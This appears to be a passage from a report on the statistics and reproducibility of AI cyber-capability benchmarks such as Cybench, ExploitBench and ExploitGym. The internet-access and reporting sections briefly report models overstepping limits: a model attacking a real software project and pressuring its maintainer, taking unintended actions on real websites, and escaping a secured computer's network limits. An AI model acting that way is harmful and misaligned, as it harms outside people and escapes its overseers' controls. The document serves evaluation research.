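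*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2026) offers CTFTiny, a suite of 50 capture-the-flag tasks chosen to represent five areas of security and intended for rapid evaluation. For tasks like those in the example, 200 attempts spread over 50 randomly chosen tasks give a standard error of 5.9 points, compared with 3.5 for one attempt at each of 200 tasks. A careful selection may do better than a random one, but a short suite is most useful for checking changes during development. A tester who already has the longer suite should use it for the final score.

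### How many attempts testers make in practice

Published assessments usually have many tasks or many attempts per task, but rarely both. The table shows the largest possible standard error of a pass-or-fail score for each design, assuming the tasks are independent. The actual errors are smaller, especially for scores near 0% or 100%.

| Test | Source | Tasks | Attempts per task | Largest error, these tasks | Largest error, similar tasks |
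|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Kassianik and colleagues | 39 | 3 | 4.6 points | 8.0 points |
| Cybench, Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 35 | 10 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| AISI's capture-the-flag suite | McFadyen and colleagues | 71 | 5 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| ExploitBench, each prompt variant | Lee and Brumley | 41 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| ExploitBench, each prompt variant, Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 41 | 5 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
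| Firefox 147 | Anthropic | 50 | 5 | 3.2 | 7.1 or more |
| ExploitGym | Wang and colleagues | 898 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| CyberGym, Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 1,507 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| The Last Ones | AISI | 1 | 10 | 15.8 | Unknown |

One attempt per task is enough to detect a large gap between models on a large suite. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%, a difference of about ten standard errors. Opus 4.6's lead over Sonnet 4.6, which scored 65%, is only slightly larger than one standard error. The two totals can't show whether that lead is real, but a task-by-task comparison might.

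Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports more attempts on ExploitBench than Lee and Brumley made. Mythos 5.1 had five attempts at each of the 41 flaws with each of two prompt variants, and it fully exploited the target in 222 of the 410 attempts. Anthropic also measured the share of capabilities the model demonstrated on each flaw, using three of the five attempts, chosen at random. If this measure gives credit for anything achieved in any of the three, as pass@k does, using a fixed number of attempts keeps the scores comparable. Averaging over all ten possible groups of three would have kept them just as comparable and used all the data.

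The same system card gives results for OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic's own test, in which a model has to find and exploit unknown flaws in about 830 open-source targets. The card doesn't state the number of attempts per target. Mythos 5.1 reached the top score 17 times, compared with 13 for Claude Mythos 5 and 4 for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic calls this a step up from both earlier models.

If each target got one attempt, Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5 is too large to be chance, but its lead over Mythos 5 could be. Even if Mythos 5.1 succeeded on all 13 of Mythos 5's targets and four more, only those four would be evidence that it is better. Two equally good models would split four such targets four to none about one time in eight. The smallest lead that passes a test at the 5% level is six to none, so Anthropic would have learned more from several more attempts at each target than from the single count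 of 17.

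## What can be concluded when an agent almost always fails or almost always succeeds?

Cheng and colleagues gave Anthropic's models 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and asked for attacks that would steal the money in a simulation. With eight attempts each, only Claude Mythos Preview exploited a contract called makina. The others may have been incapable of it, but a model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would fail all eight about one time in 17. The usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), does not reflect this uncertainty because it is zero whenever every attempt ends the same way.

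### What a run of failures rules out

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still plausible:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an agent fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. This is a one-sided 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate, ten failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. An attacker may also try more than once, and if the agent failed all n test attempts, the chance of at least one success in k tries could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

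| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Highest plausible chance of success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | over 99% |
| 5 | 45% | over 99% |
| 8 | 31% | 98% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A tester who sees ten failures in a row can't rule out with 95% confidence that an attacker with ten tries would almost certainly succeed. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 100 tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 5,840 failures in a row.

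By the same formula, a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success needs 59 attempts if the true success rate is 5% and 299 if it is 1%. Those 299 attempts would cost about $3,000 at $10 each, or about $61,000 at the $204 per attempt that Mythos Preview cost on ExploitBench.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits for Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts. If there were 300 attempts, the success rate was 0.7%, and a tester who made only ten attempts would have had a 94% chance of seeing no successes.

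Pooling results across tasks gives a tighter bound on the average success rate but not on the rate for any single task. In the plain version of ExploitBench, Claude Opus 4.7 never achieved full code execution in 123 attempts, three on each of 41 flaws. Its average success rate on those flaws is probably below 2.4%, but its rate on any one of them could be as high as 63%.

These bounds apply only to the agent as tested. If a low token cap, a refusal or a broken target ended the attempts, even 300 failures are weak evidence about what the model could do without that obstacle.

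A single success is much more informative than a failure, because an agent can't realistically guess a flag. If the scorer is sound, one capture proves that the agent can solve the task. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only after at least two successes in five attempts, to exclude lucky ones. That makes sense for tracking dependable skill, but a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would meet this threshold only 26% of the time. Single successes should also count when the decision is about danger.

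### Why pass@k can't safely go beyond the attempts made

The pass@k formula counts groups of k among the attempts made, so it can't give pass@10 from five attempts. With so few attempts, any figure for pass@10 depends on an assumption about how success rates vary between tasks.

ExploitGym gave each model one attempt per flaw, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898, or 17%. If it always succeeds on those flaws and never on the others, its pass@2, the share of flaws it exploits at least once in two attempts, is also 17%. If it has the same 17% chance on every flaw, its pass@2 is 32% and its pass@100 is nearly 100%. Testing thousands more flaws once each would not show which is right. A second attempt at each flaw would be enough to estimate pass@2, but not pass@3.

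Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, apart from special cases, n attempts per task determine pass@k only up to k = n, however many tasks there are. They measured the resulting uncertainty on public records of language models answering maths and coding problems 10,000 times each. Llama-3-70B left about 3% of a set of maths problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Results from 16 attempts per problem would have been consistent with anything from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 attempts, the range shrank to 3.1% to 3.2%. These ranges leave out the sampling error from having only 128 problems, so a real forecast would be less certain.

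Forecasters fit curves to a limited number of attempts to predict the results of many more. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice of fitting a straight line to pass@k values on logarithmic axes. The values all come from the same attempts, so their errors are related, and a pattern at small k may not hold at larger k. They instead assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each task. They also make more attempts at the hardest tasks. Their forecasts were much closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts than those from older methods.

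But the beta distribution can also fail badly. On a set of 127 school maths problems, Singh and Singh found that it predicted 0.001% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, when the real figure was about 0.2%. Nearly all of the remaining failures came from one problem that the model solved 13 times in 10,000, while it solved each of the others more than 20% of the time. The distribution was fitted mostly to easy problems, so it missed the hard one. A hacking suite with one very hard task could produce the same error.

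A beta distribution also implies that every task has some chance of success, so the forecast success rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts, k, grows, even if some tasks are impossible. Kazdan and colleagues assume that attempts are independent, but a real attacker would normally learn from earlier failures, so even a correct pass@k could understate the danger.

### Multiplying success rates over milestones

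When an agent never completes a task, testers may still be able to measure how often it completes the parts. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing a task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. The tester starts the agent many times from the beginning of each milestone, with the earlier ones already done, and multiplies the success rates:

$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\times P(M_2 \mid M_1)\times \dots \times P(M_k \mid M_{k-1})$$

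Suppose an attack has three stages, each with a 10% success rate, so that the whole attack succeeds 0.1% of the time. A tester who ran 100 full attempts would have about a 90% chance of seeing no successes. Starting 100 attempts at each stage would give around ten successes per stage. The standard error of the estimated overall rate would fall from 0.3 percentage points to 0.05, at about the same cost if each stage takes a third as long as the full attack.

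Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the milestone method on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. The tasks involved the command line, Python, logic and maths, but no hacking. The researchers ran 100 full attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. When a full attempt counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the measured success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one task. When only the final answer had to be right, it fell outside the interval on seven tasks, because the milestone estimates were consistently too low.

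The estimates were too low because agents found other routes to the answer. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps depend on each other, which favours the method, so the error may be larger on open-ended tasks. Hacking agents often take unplanned routes, such as through the misconfigured router on Zero Energy or the unintended flaws in ExploitGym, and a milestone estimate would have missed these.

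### Counting an expert's help

When an agent couldn't pass a single milestone, Phuong and colleagues had a human expert help it. At each step the model produced several next actions, ranked by the probability it assigned them, and the expert picked the first that seemed to make progress. If that action was number i on the list, they multiplied the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). For example, if the expert picks the first, third and first actions over three steps, the estimated success rate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%.

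This method underestimates success because it halves the estimate at each step, even when the expert picks the model's most likely action. A 20-step task that the model would nearly always complete therefore gets an estimated success rate of less than one in a million. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, the estimates were far too low on every task and had little relation to the real success rates. They consider the method unreliable for safety decisions. It may still help show whether a model can produce the necessary actions at all, though an expert has to read several options at every step.

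### How much an attacker keeps after a failure

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) extend the milestone method from one attempt to a long campaign in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. For an agent that fails at every milestone, they ask how many tries an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The number depends on whether a failure sends the attacker back to the start.

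They apply this to one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed ten times at each of four milestones. If every failure erases all progress, the 1% limit holds with 97.5% confidence for up to 185 tries, where a try is one attempt at one milestone. If the attacker keeps every milestone already passed, it holds for only ten. An intruder who loses all access after a mistake resembles the first case, while one who keeps stolen passwords is closer to the second.

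The method's precision depends heavily on its assumptions. Forty failed attempts at a full task would show only that the agent's success rate is probably below 8.8%. Forty failures spread over four milestones give an upper limit of 0.006% on the success rate for one complete trial, over 1,000 times lower, because the calculation multiplies four small rates.

That multiplication is wrong if the milestones depend on the same insight. Suppose an agent thinks of the right technique in 10% of campaigns, and the technique gets it through two milestones. Multiplying the rates gives 1%, but the agent completes both milestones 10% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that there are no other routes and that an agent does no better in states it reaches itself than in the prepared ones, and the milestone tests don't check either assumption.

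### Partial credit

Testers can also report how far the agent got without converting it into a probability. ExploitBench makes 16 separate checks of what the agent achieved, which Lee and Brumley group into five tiers. In order, the tiers require the agent to run the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain some control of memory inside V8's sandbox, reach memory outside it, and take control of the program. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts at the plain version of the test. The last column counts the flaws on which the model ran code of its own choice.

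| Model | Ran faulty code | Triggered flaw | Control inside sandbox | Access beyond sandbox | Ran own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail score would give the last four models zero. Partial credit shows that Haiku 4.5 is far behind and that most models stop at the sandbox. How the others rank depends on the stage compared, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on more flaws than GPT-5.5 did but never got beyond it.

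Adding the flags into one number can mislead, because five of the 16 are for running the faulty code and triggering the flaw. An agent could score 31% without building any part of an exploit. *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, a 2026 paper on agents that exploit known flaws, therefore separately reports the share of runs that get beyond the sandbox. It uses this threshold because several public models reach the stage before it but struggle to advance.

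Progress at one stage is also weak evidence about the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on 16 flaws but didn't get beyond it on any of them. If those flaws are typical, the formula used for failed attempts shows that the model could still get beyond the sandbox on up to 17% of such flaws, given three attempts at each.

The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on AISI's range The Last Ones and finished all 32 in three of ten attempts. An agent that always stopped at step 22 would have the same average but never take over the network. The average shows progress before any model finishes, but the number of completions has to be reported with it. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off on this range before reaching the token cap. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos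 Preview was already completing most of the steps.

Anthropic's Firefox test uses a simpler scale, with half a point for a controlled crash and a full point for running code. A score of 50% could therefore mean that every attempt ended in a controlled crash, or that half produced a full exploit and the rest scored nothing.

### When every attempt succeeds

Anthropic ran 35 Cybench challenges ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved every challenge on every attempt. The bound used for repeated failures can also be applied to repeated successes. Ten successes out of ten show that the success rate on a single challenge is probably at least 74%, and all 350 successes together put the average rate across the challenges above 99.1%. If the 35 challenges were a random sample of similar ones, the model could still be unable to solve up to 8% of such challenges.

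Anthropic concluded that Cybench is no longer informative enough about the best models. More attempts could bring the model's 99.1% score closer to 100%, but they couldn't show how it would do on harder tasks. Distinguishing an agent that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 99.9% of the time would take about 1,060 attempts by each, and the agent with the higher success rate might still be worse at harder tasks.

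In the simplest statistical model of ability, an attempt at a task with success rate p provides information in proportion to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so one attempt at a task the agent solves half the time provides about as much information as 25 attempts at a task it solves 99% of the time.

Combining many tests still gives an uncertain score if most of them are too easy for the model. Anthropic estimates an overall ability score for each model from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal and many not about security. It found that most of these benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made that model's score more uncertain.

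Scoring errors also matter more when an agent's success rate is near 100%. While preparing its Cybench results, Anthropic found that its scorer had marked some correct answers as wrong.

### Why the error bands on AISI's time horizons widen

To find the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, AISI needs tasks long enough for the success rate to fall that far. In May 2026 it had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview never failed any of them. GPT-5.5 had failed attempts on only one, and it solved that task every time once AISI removed the token cap.

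With so few failures on long tasks, many curves fit the results. The success rate might drop sharply just after 12 hours or stay high for much longer. The fitted horizon depends on failures on shorter tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve, so AISI's error bands extend far upwards for both models.

AISI's bootstrap shows why, because any particular task is missing from about 37% of the random redraws. GPT-5.5 had failures on only one long task. When a redraw omits that task, no long-task failure pulls the curve down, and the estimated horizon can jump. For Mythos Preview, no redraw contains a failure on a long task.

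Running the six tasks another 100 times would hardly narrow the bands. Even if Mythos Preview solved them every time, up to 39% of similar long tasks could still be beyond it, because six tasks are a small sample. To show that a model can solve at least 80% of such tasks, AISI would need to test it on about 14 and see it solve every one. More timings of human experts would also help, because AISI has few for its six longest tasks.

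AISI needs still harder tasks to measure where the best models begin to fail. In May it was developing new ranges and adding active defences to them. GPT-6.2 Astra completed even the harder Zero Energy range in all 12 attempts, so its success rate there is probably at least 78% and could be 100%. Completion time can still distinguish agents on a range they always finish. A suite also stays useful for longer if it includes tasks that no current model can solve, because these leave room to measure later models, provided the testers have a working solution for each task.

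## Can another team, or the same team later, get the same result?

Anthropic has published two different scores for the same model on the same test. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 67% of the 1,507 known flaws in CyberGym. A note in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives 74%, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that collects AI test results. With the same setup, chance would produce a gap of more than 3.4 points less than one time in 20. The scaffold, the tasks, the scoring or the hosted model probably changed, but we can't tell which from the two scores alone.

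### Three ways to repeat a test

People use "reproducible" for three different things. An exact rerun gives the same output, token for token. Rescoring means recalculating the score from saved records of the original attempts. In a replication, a team makes new attempts with a fresh setup and checks whether they support the same conclusion.

| Test | Exact rerun | Rescoring | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
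| Question set, model on the tester's own machines | Yes, with suitable software | Yes | Yes |
| Question set, hosted model | Not guaranteed | Yes, from the raw answers | Yes, while the model is available |
| Public hacking tasks | Hardly ever | Yes, if the testers publish full records | Yes, but with a wide margin of error |
| Private hacking tasks | Hardly ever | Only for the owner and teams it gives records to | Only for the owner and teams it admits |

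Exact reruns are unrealistic for agents because an agent reads its target's output, which often contains times, process IDs and memory addresses that change each time the target starts. Even a perfectly consistent model would therefore get different input. A tester can still replay the agent's saved commands or its finished exploit to check whether the environment behaves as it did before.

Rescoring existing records is cheap because nobody has to pay to run the model again. Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic gave its ExploitBench results and transcripts to the benchmark's developers, who verified them. The records for other models are public. Epoch AI used them to calculate its own measure, the average share of capabilities reached, taking the better of the two prompt variants for each flaw. There are no public records for Mythos Preview, so Epoch AI had to rely on the averages on the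 benchmark's website.

Saved records also help when the scoring rule is in doubt, because anyone who has them can recalculate the score under a different rule. In Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, a task should count as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. But if a tester sets the number of attempts and forgets to set a separate scoring option, the score is the average success rate instead. For an agent with a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt, the score after ten attempts would be 20% instead of 89%.

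Rescoring can't show that the attempts were sound. If the target was easier than the testers described, rescoring will produce the same misleading score. A replication can expose such a problem, but it is imprecise when there are few tasks. Two teams with identical setups, each making three attempts at Cybench's 39 tasks, could get scores that differ by as much as 13 points through chance alone. They might still agree that one model is well ahead of another, which is a more realistic goal than matching percentages.

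### One name, several models

Results published under one model name can come from different versions of the model. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview includes findings from outside partners, who had tested an early snapshot. AISI's later results, including the first time any model completed both of its ranges, came from a newer checkpoint (a saved state of the model from later in its training). AISI notes that its estimates can shift noticeably between versions of one model, even without a new release.

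The two versions led to a public disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that the early version, which several testers had used, was hardly better, but that the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. It estimates that the April version was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend on cyber benchmarks (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of that trend. A replication with one version could therefore have contradicted a correct result from the other.

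On most interfaces, when safeguards flag a request to Claude Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the safeguards fired consistently across its cyber tests, so someone who tests Fable 5.1 on hacking through these interfaces mostly measures Opus 4.8.

The model may also become unavailable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that only vetted organisations can use the Mythos models, and its list of announcements records a period when Mythos 5 was unavailable under export controls.

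Models that anyone can download avoid these problems only if the tester also runs them. For *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI sent the same multiple-choice science questions to several open models through different hosting companies. Every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers off early, and one ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so its scores were the same at all three levels. The hosts did worse with a newly released model than with established ones. Companies usually fix such faults over time, so the same model could score higher in a replication a few months later.

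### Scaffolds and ageing software

The scaffold often affects the result more than anything else the tester controls. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. This also affects comparisons built from published scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the outside results Epoch AI collected generally don't use one scaffold for all models.

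Wang and colleagues ran each model on ExploitGym in a recommended command-line program, such as Claude Code or Codex. This shows realistically what users can do, but companies update these programs often, so anyone repeating the test needs the same version. ExploitBench has one fixed scaffold for all models. Anthropic used it when testing Claude Mythos 5.1, which makes the result easier to repeat, though the model might have done better in Anthropic's own program.

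A company's own results can also become hard to compare over time if it changes its test setup. Epoch AI found that OpenAI had tested o3 and earlier models on its capture-the-flag suite with one setup, and GPT-5 and later models with a "refactored" one. Epoch AI treats the results from each setup as a separate set. Part of any jump between o3 and GPT-5 could come from the new setup.

Hardware has a smaller effect on most tests, except for exploits that depend on timing and tests with a limit in hours.

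A hands-on test can change or stop working even if nobody edits it, because it depends on other software. A multiple-choice question set is a text file that will still open in ten years, although some of its answers may be out of date. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym* is a 236 GB download and uses four containers: one for the agent, one each for the vulnerable and repaired programs, and one that passes attacks to them. Testers usually build containers from a recipe that downloads packages from the internet. A year later, the same recipe may download newer versions or fail because a package has disappeared. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt old programs for ExploitGym, they had to deal with missing dependencies, incompatible compilers and files left over from earlier builds.

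The usual remedy is to save the finished container image and publish its digest, a fingerprint calculated from the contents, so that another team can check that it has the same image. Software outside the container can still change. AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) came out on September 25, and *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) followed 59 days later. Most releases probably don't change any given test, but a tester who doesn't record the version can't check whether the test changed.

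Shared tools should make replication easier. AISI built Inspect Cyber, a toolkit for hacking tests, partly because teams that each write their own setup struggle to reproduce and verify one another's results. A proposal on the funding site Manifund for Inspect Evals, a collection of shared tests, summarises feedback from six people at AISI and two at its American counterpart, CAISI. Users still didn't trust the implementations enough to skip their own checks, and they reported faults that gave no error message, such as badly configured tools.

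### Why Cybench has 40, 39 or 35 tasks

A "Cybench score" can be based on different sets of tasks. Zhang and colleagues published Cybench with 40 tasks. The Inspect Evals version has had 39 since March 2026, when its maintainers removed MOTP because of its licence. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35, citing "infrastructural constraints", and doesn't name the five it left out.

Removing one task makes little difference. An agent that solves 20 of the 40 tasks scores 50%, and without MOTP it would score 48.7% or 51.3%, depending on whether it had solved MOTP. Removing five tasks matters more, because an agent that solves 20 of the remaining 35 scores 57% but could score anywhere from 50% to 62.5% on all 40. Mythos Preview's 100% would be at least 87.5% on the full set. The missing tasks may also be unusual, since a task that is hard to host may need several servers or an old operating system.

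In Anthropic's card, Mythos Preview made ten attempts per task, while the three older models made 30. The unequal numbers don't make a comparison of pass@1 unfair, though they would for the share of tasks solved at least once. Anthropic also warns that the older models' scores may not match those it published earlier, because it has since corrected grading errors.

Other tests have lost tasks too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI uses 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench and gives the agent neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI ran two of its models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. The tasks can also change while their number stays the same. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe revising the benchmark's tasks and infrastructure to close loopholes, so a CVE-Bench score without a version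 number could come from either version.

Even careful readers can easily confuse versions of a test. Epoch AI describes SCONE-bench, Anthropic's smart-contract test, as having 405 contracts and lists Mythos Preview's score as 100%, citing a remark that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. The remark appears to come from Cheng and colleagues, who were writing about an updated version with 12 contracts. If so, Epoch AI compared a score on 12 contracts with other models' scores on 405.

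Inspect Evals tracks changes to the Cybench tasks well. Its version label changed to 3-A when the MOTP task was removed, and to 3-B in June 2026, when the options for hosting the containers changed. A tester can identify the task list by reporting "Cybench, Inspect Evals version 3-B".

### ExploitGym's 29 missing tasks

Wang and colleagues described 898 ExploitGym tasks in May 2026, and Anthropic used the same number that month. Anthropic's later system card for Mythos 5.1 gives the number as 869.

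| Target | May 2026 | Mythos 5.1 card | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 502 | 18 |
| V8 | 185 | 181 | 4 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 186 | 7 |
| Total | 898 | 869 | 29 |

Anthropic gives no reason for the change. The best evidence is shirman's unofficial page, *ExploitGym Complete Answers*, which has the same three counts and calls them the current public release. So the developers probably removed the 29 tasks for everyone, rather than Anthropic choosing its own subset. Their reason is unclear, but the tasks may have been faulty, duplicated or impossible to share.

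Mythos Preview scored 17.5% on the original list, with 157 successes. If all 29 missing tasks were among those successes, its score on the shorter list would be 14.7%, and if none were, 18.1%. A bigger uncertainty is how many of the flaws can be exploited at all. The benchmark's developers privately told Epoch AI that they expect 60% to 70% to be exploitable with defences off. On that estimate, Mythos Preview succeeded on 25% to 29% of the exploitable flaws.

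The judging also changed. For the Mythos 5.1 card, each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, so a strict model would score lower than an equally capable but lenient one. To compare Mythos 5.1 with the 157 from May, a team would need to run both models on the same 869 tasks, with the same judge and time limit.

### Internet access

When an agent has open internet access, the test changes slightly from day to day. A download server may fail, or somebody may publish a solution. Epoch AI warns that agents with web search may find the original dataset or a site that has copied parts of it. Testers can block such sites, but new ones keep appearing, so a blocklist becomes less effective over time.

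Testers therefore need to report what the agent could reach on the network. The Inspect Evals version of Zhang and colleagues' tasks can run in Docker, which leaves the network open, or in Kubernetes, which lets the tester restrict the agent to certain sites. The documentation lists Kubernetes as the default in one place and Docker in another, so a reader can't tell which was used if a report says only "default settings". Testers are unlikely to choose Docker by accident, because the software makes them acknowledge the risk before starting it.

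Open internet access also lets an agent reach real systems. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July test in which Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. The same month, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

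That decision makes the tests safer. It also makes them easier to repeat, because a closed network with saved copies of the necessary packages stays the same. But the tests become less realistic, since real attackers can look things up and download tools. Scores from before and after the suspension may not be comparable if the agent used the internet in the earlier tests.

A log of the connections that left the test network is better evidence of what an agent accessed than a written rule about what it was allowed to access. Anthropic describes a test in which a simulated user told an earlier version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer. The computer was meant to reach only a few services, but the model gained broad internet access.

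### Private and public tasks

Some developers keep their tasks private so that solutions don't end up in a model's training data or web search results. AISI's capture-the-flag suite, Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test and OpenAI's 15 cyber ranges are private. Public tasks such as ExploitGym's are more exposed. Wang and colleagues thought there was some protection because complete solutions weren't widely available. Since then, shirman has put up a page that offers answers to every ExploitGym task, and warns that they would invalidate the test for any model that had seen them. If the ExploitGym developers' estimate is right, working exploits can't exist for all 869 flaws, but even partial answers could help a model.

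When tasks are private, outsiders have to take the result on trust. Zhuo and colleagues found broken tasks in three public suites because they could run them, but nobody outside AISI can do the same for its suite. The published results are also difficult to use. Epoch AI had to read many of AISI's scores off graphs. It left out Mythos Preview's result on Cooling Tower because AISI gave the number of completed attacks but not the average number of steps. XBOW, a security company with its own web-hacking test, published its results as a graph, and Epoch AI could not confirm any further details with the company.

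Outsiders have to trust Irregular when they compare labs' scores on CyScenarioBench, its private test of attacks from start to finish. Anthropic lists 76.3% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, and adds that "each lab's scores are based on unique tasks". If OpenAI's tasks were harder, that would explain some of the 15-point gap. When Epoch AI asked in June 2026, Irregular confirmed that scores were comparable between labs, but this came before these two scores, and only Irregular can check whether the task sets are equally hard.

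Whether to make a test public or keep it private depends on which error would do more harm. Leaked solutions make a model look more capable than it is, so a company that relies on a leaked test may be too cautious about releasing the model. An undetected fault in a private test can hide a dangerous ability, which is the worse error when deciding whether to release a model. That is a good reason to let an independent team inspect private tasks and records, as ExploitBench's developers inspected Anthropic's transcripts. Leakage is the greater worry when a test is used to claim publicly that one model beats another.

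New public tasks avoid some of this trade-off. Cheng and colleagues used 12 smart contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have learned the attacks in training. They also released the data and the test program, so outsiders can check the result. Later models may have seen the attacks, which makes the advantage temporary. Developers of private tests could similarly publish old tasks once models solve them too easily for the scores to be useful.

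### What testers should report

A team that wants to repeat an interactive assessment needs most of the following information.

| What to report | Case that shows why |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, hosting company and dates of the runs | The early and April versions of Mythos Preview led to different conclusions |
| Safeguards, account status and any substitute model | Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests to Fable 5.1 |
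| Scaffold, its version and all prompts | A different scaffold changed coding scores by up to 15% |
| Container digests and the version of the test software | ExploitGym's old programs no longer built without repairs |
| Machines, token budget and time limit | Slower machines leave less working time in ExploitGym's two hours |
| Names of the tasks used, with a reason for each omission | Anthropic ran 35 Cybench tasks without naming the other five |
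| Attempts per task, scoring rule and judge | The same ten attempts at 3CB could score 20% or 89% |
| Network rules and a log of outside connections | Mythos Preview got past the limits on a secured computer |
| Who can inspect private tasks | Only Irregular can compare the labs' CyScenarioBench tasks |
| Full transcripts and the files the agent produced | ExploitBench's developers could verify runs they hadn't made |

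For a question set, the tester needs to report only the model version and host, the question file version, the prompt, the model settings and the rule for reading answers. The raw answers to 2,000 questions fit in one small file, so the tester can publish those too.
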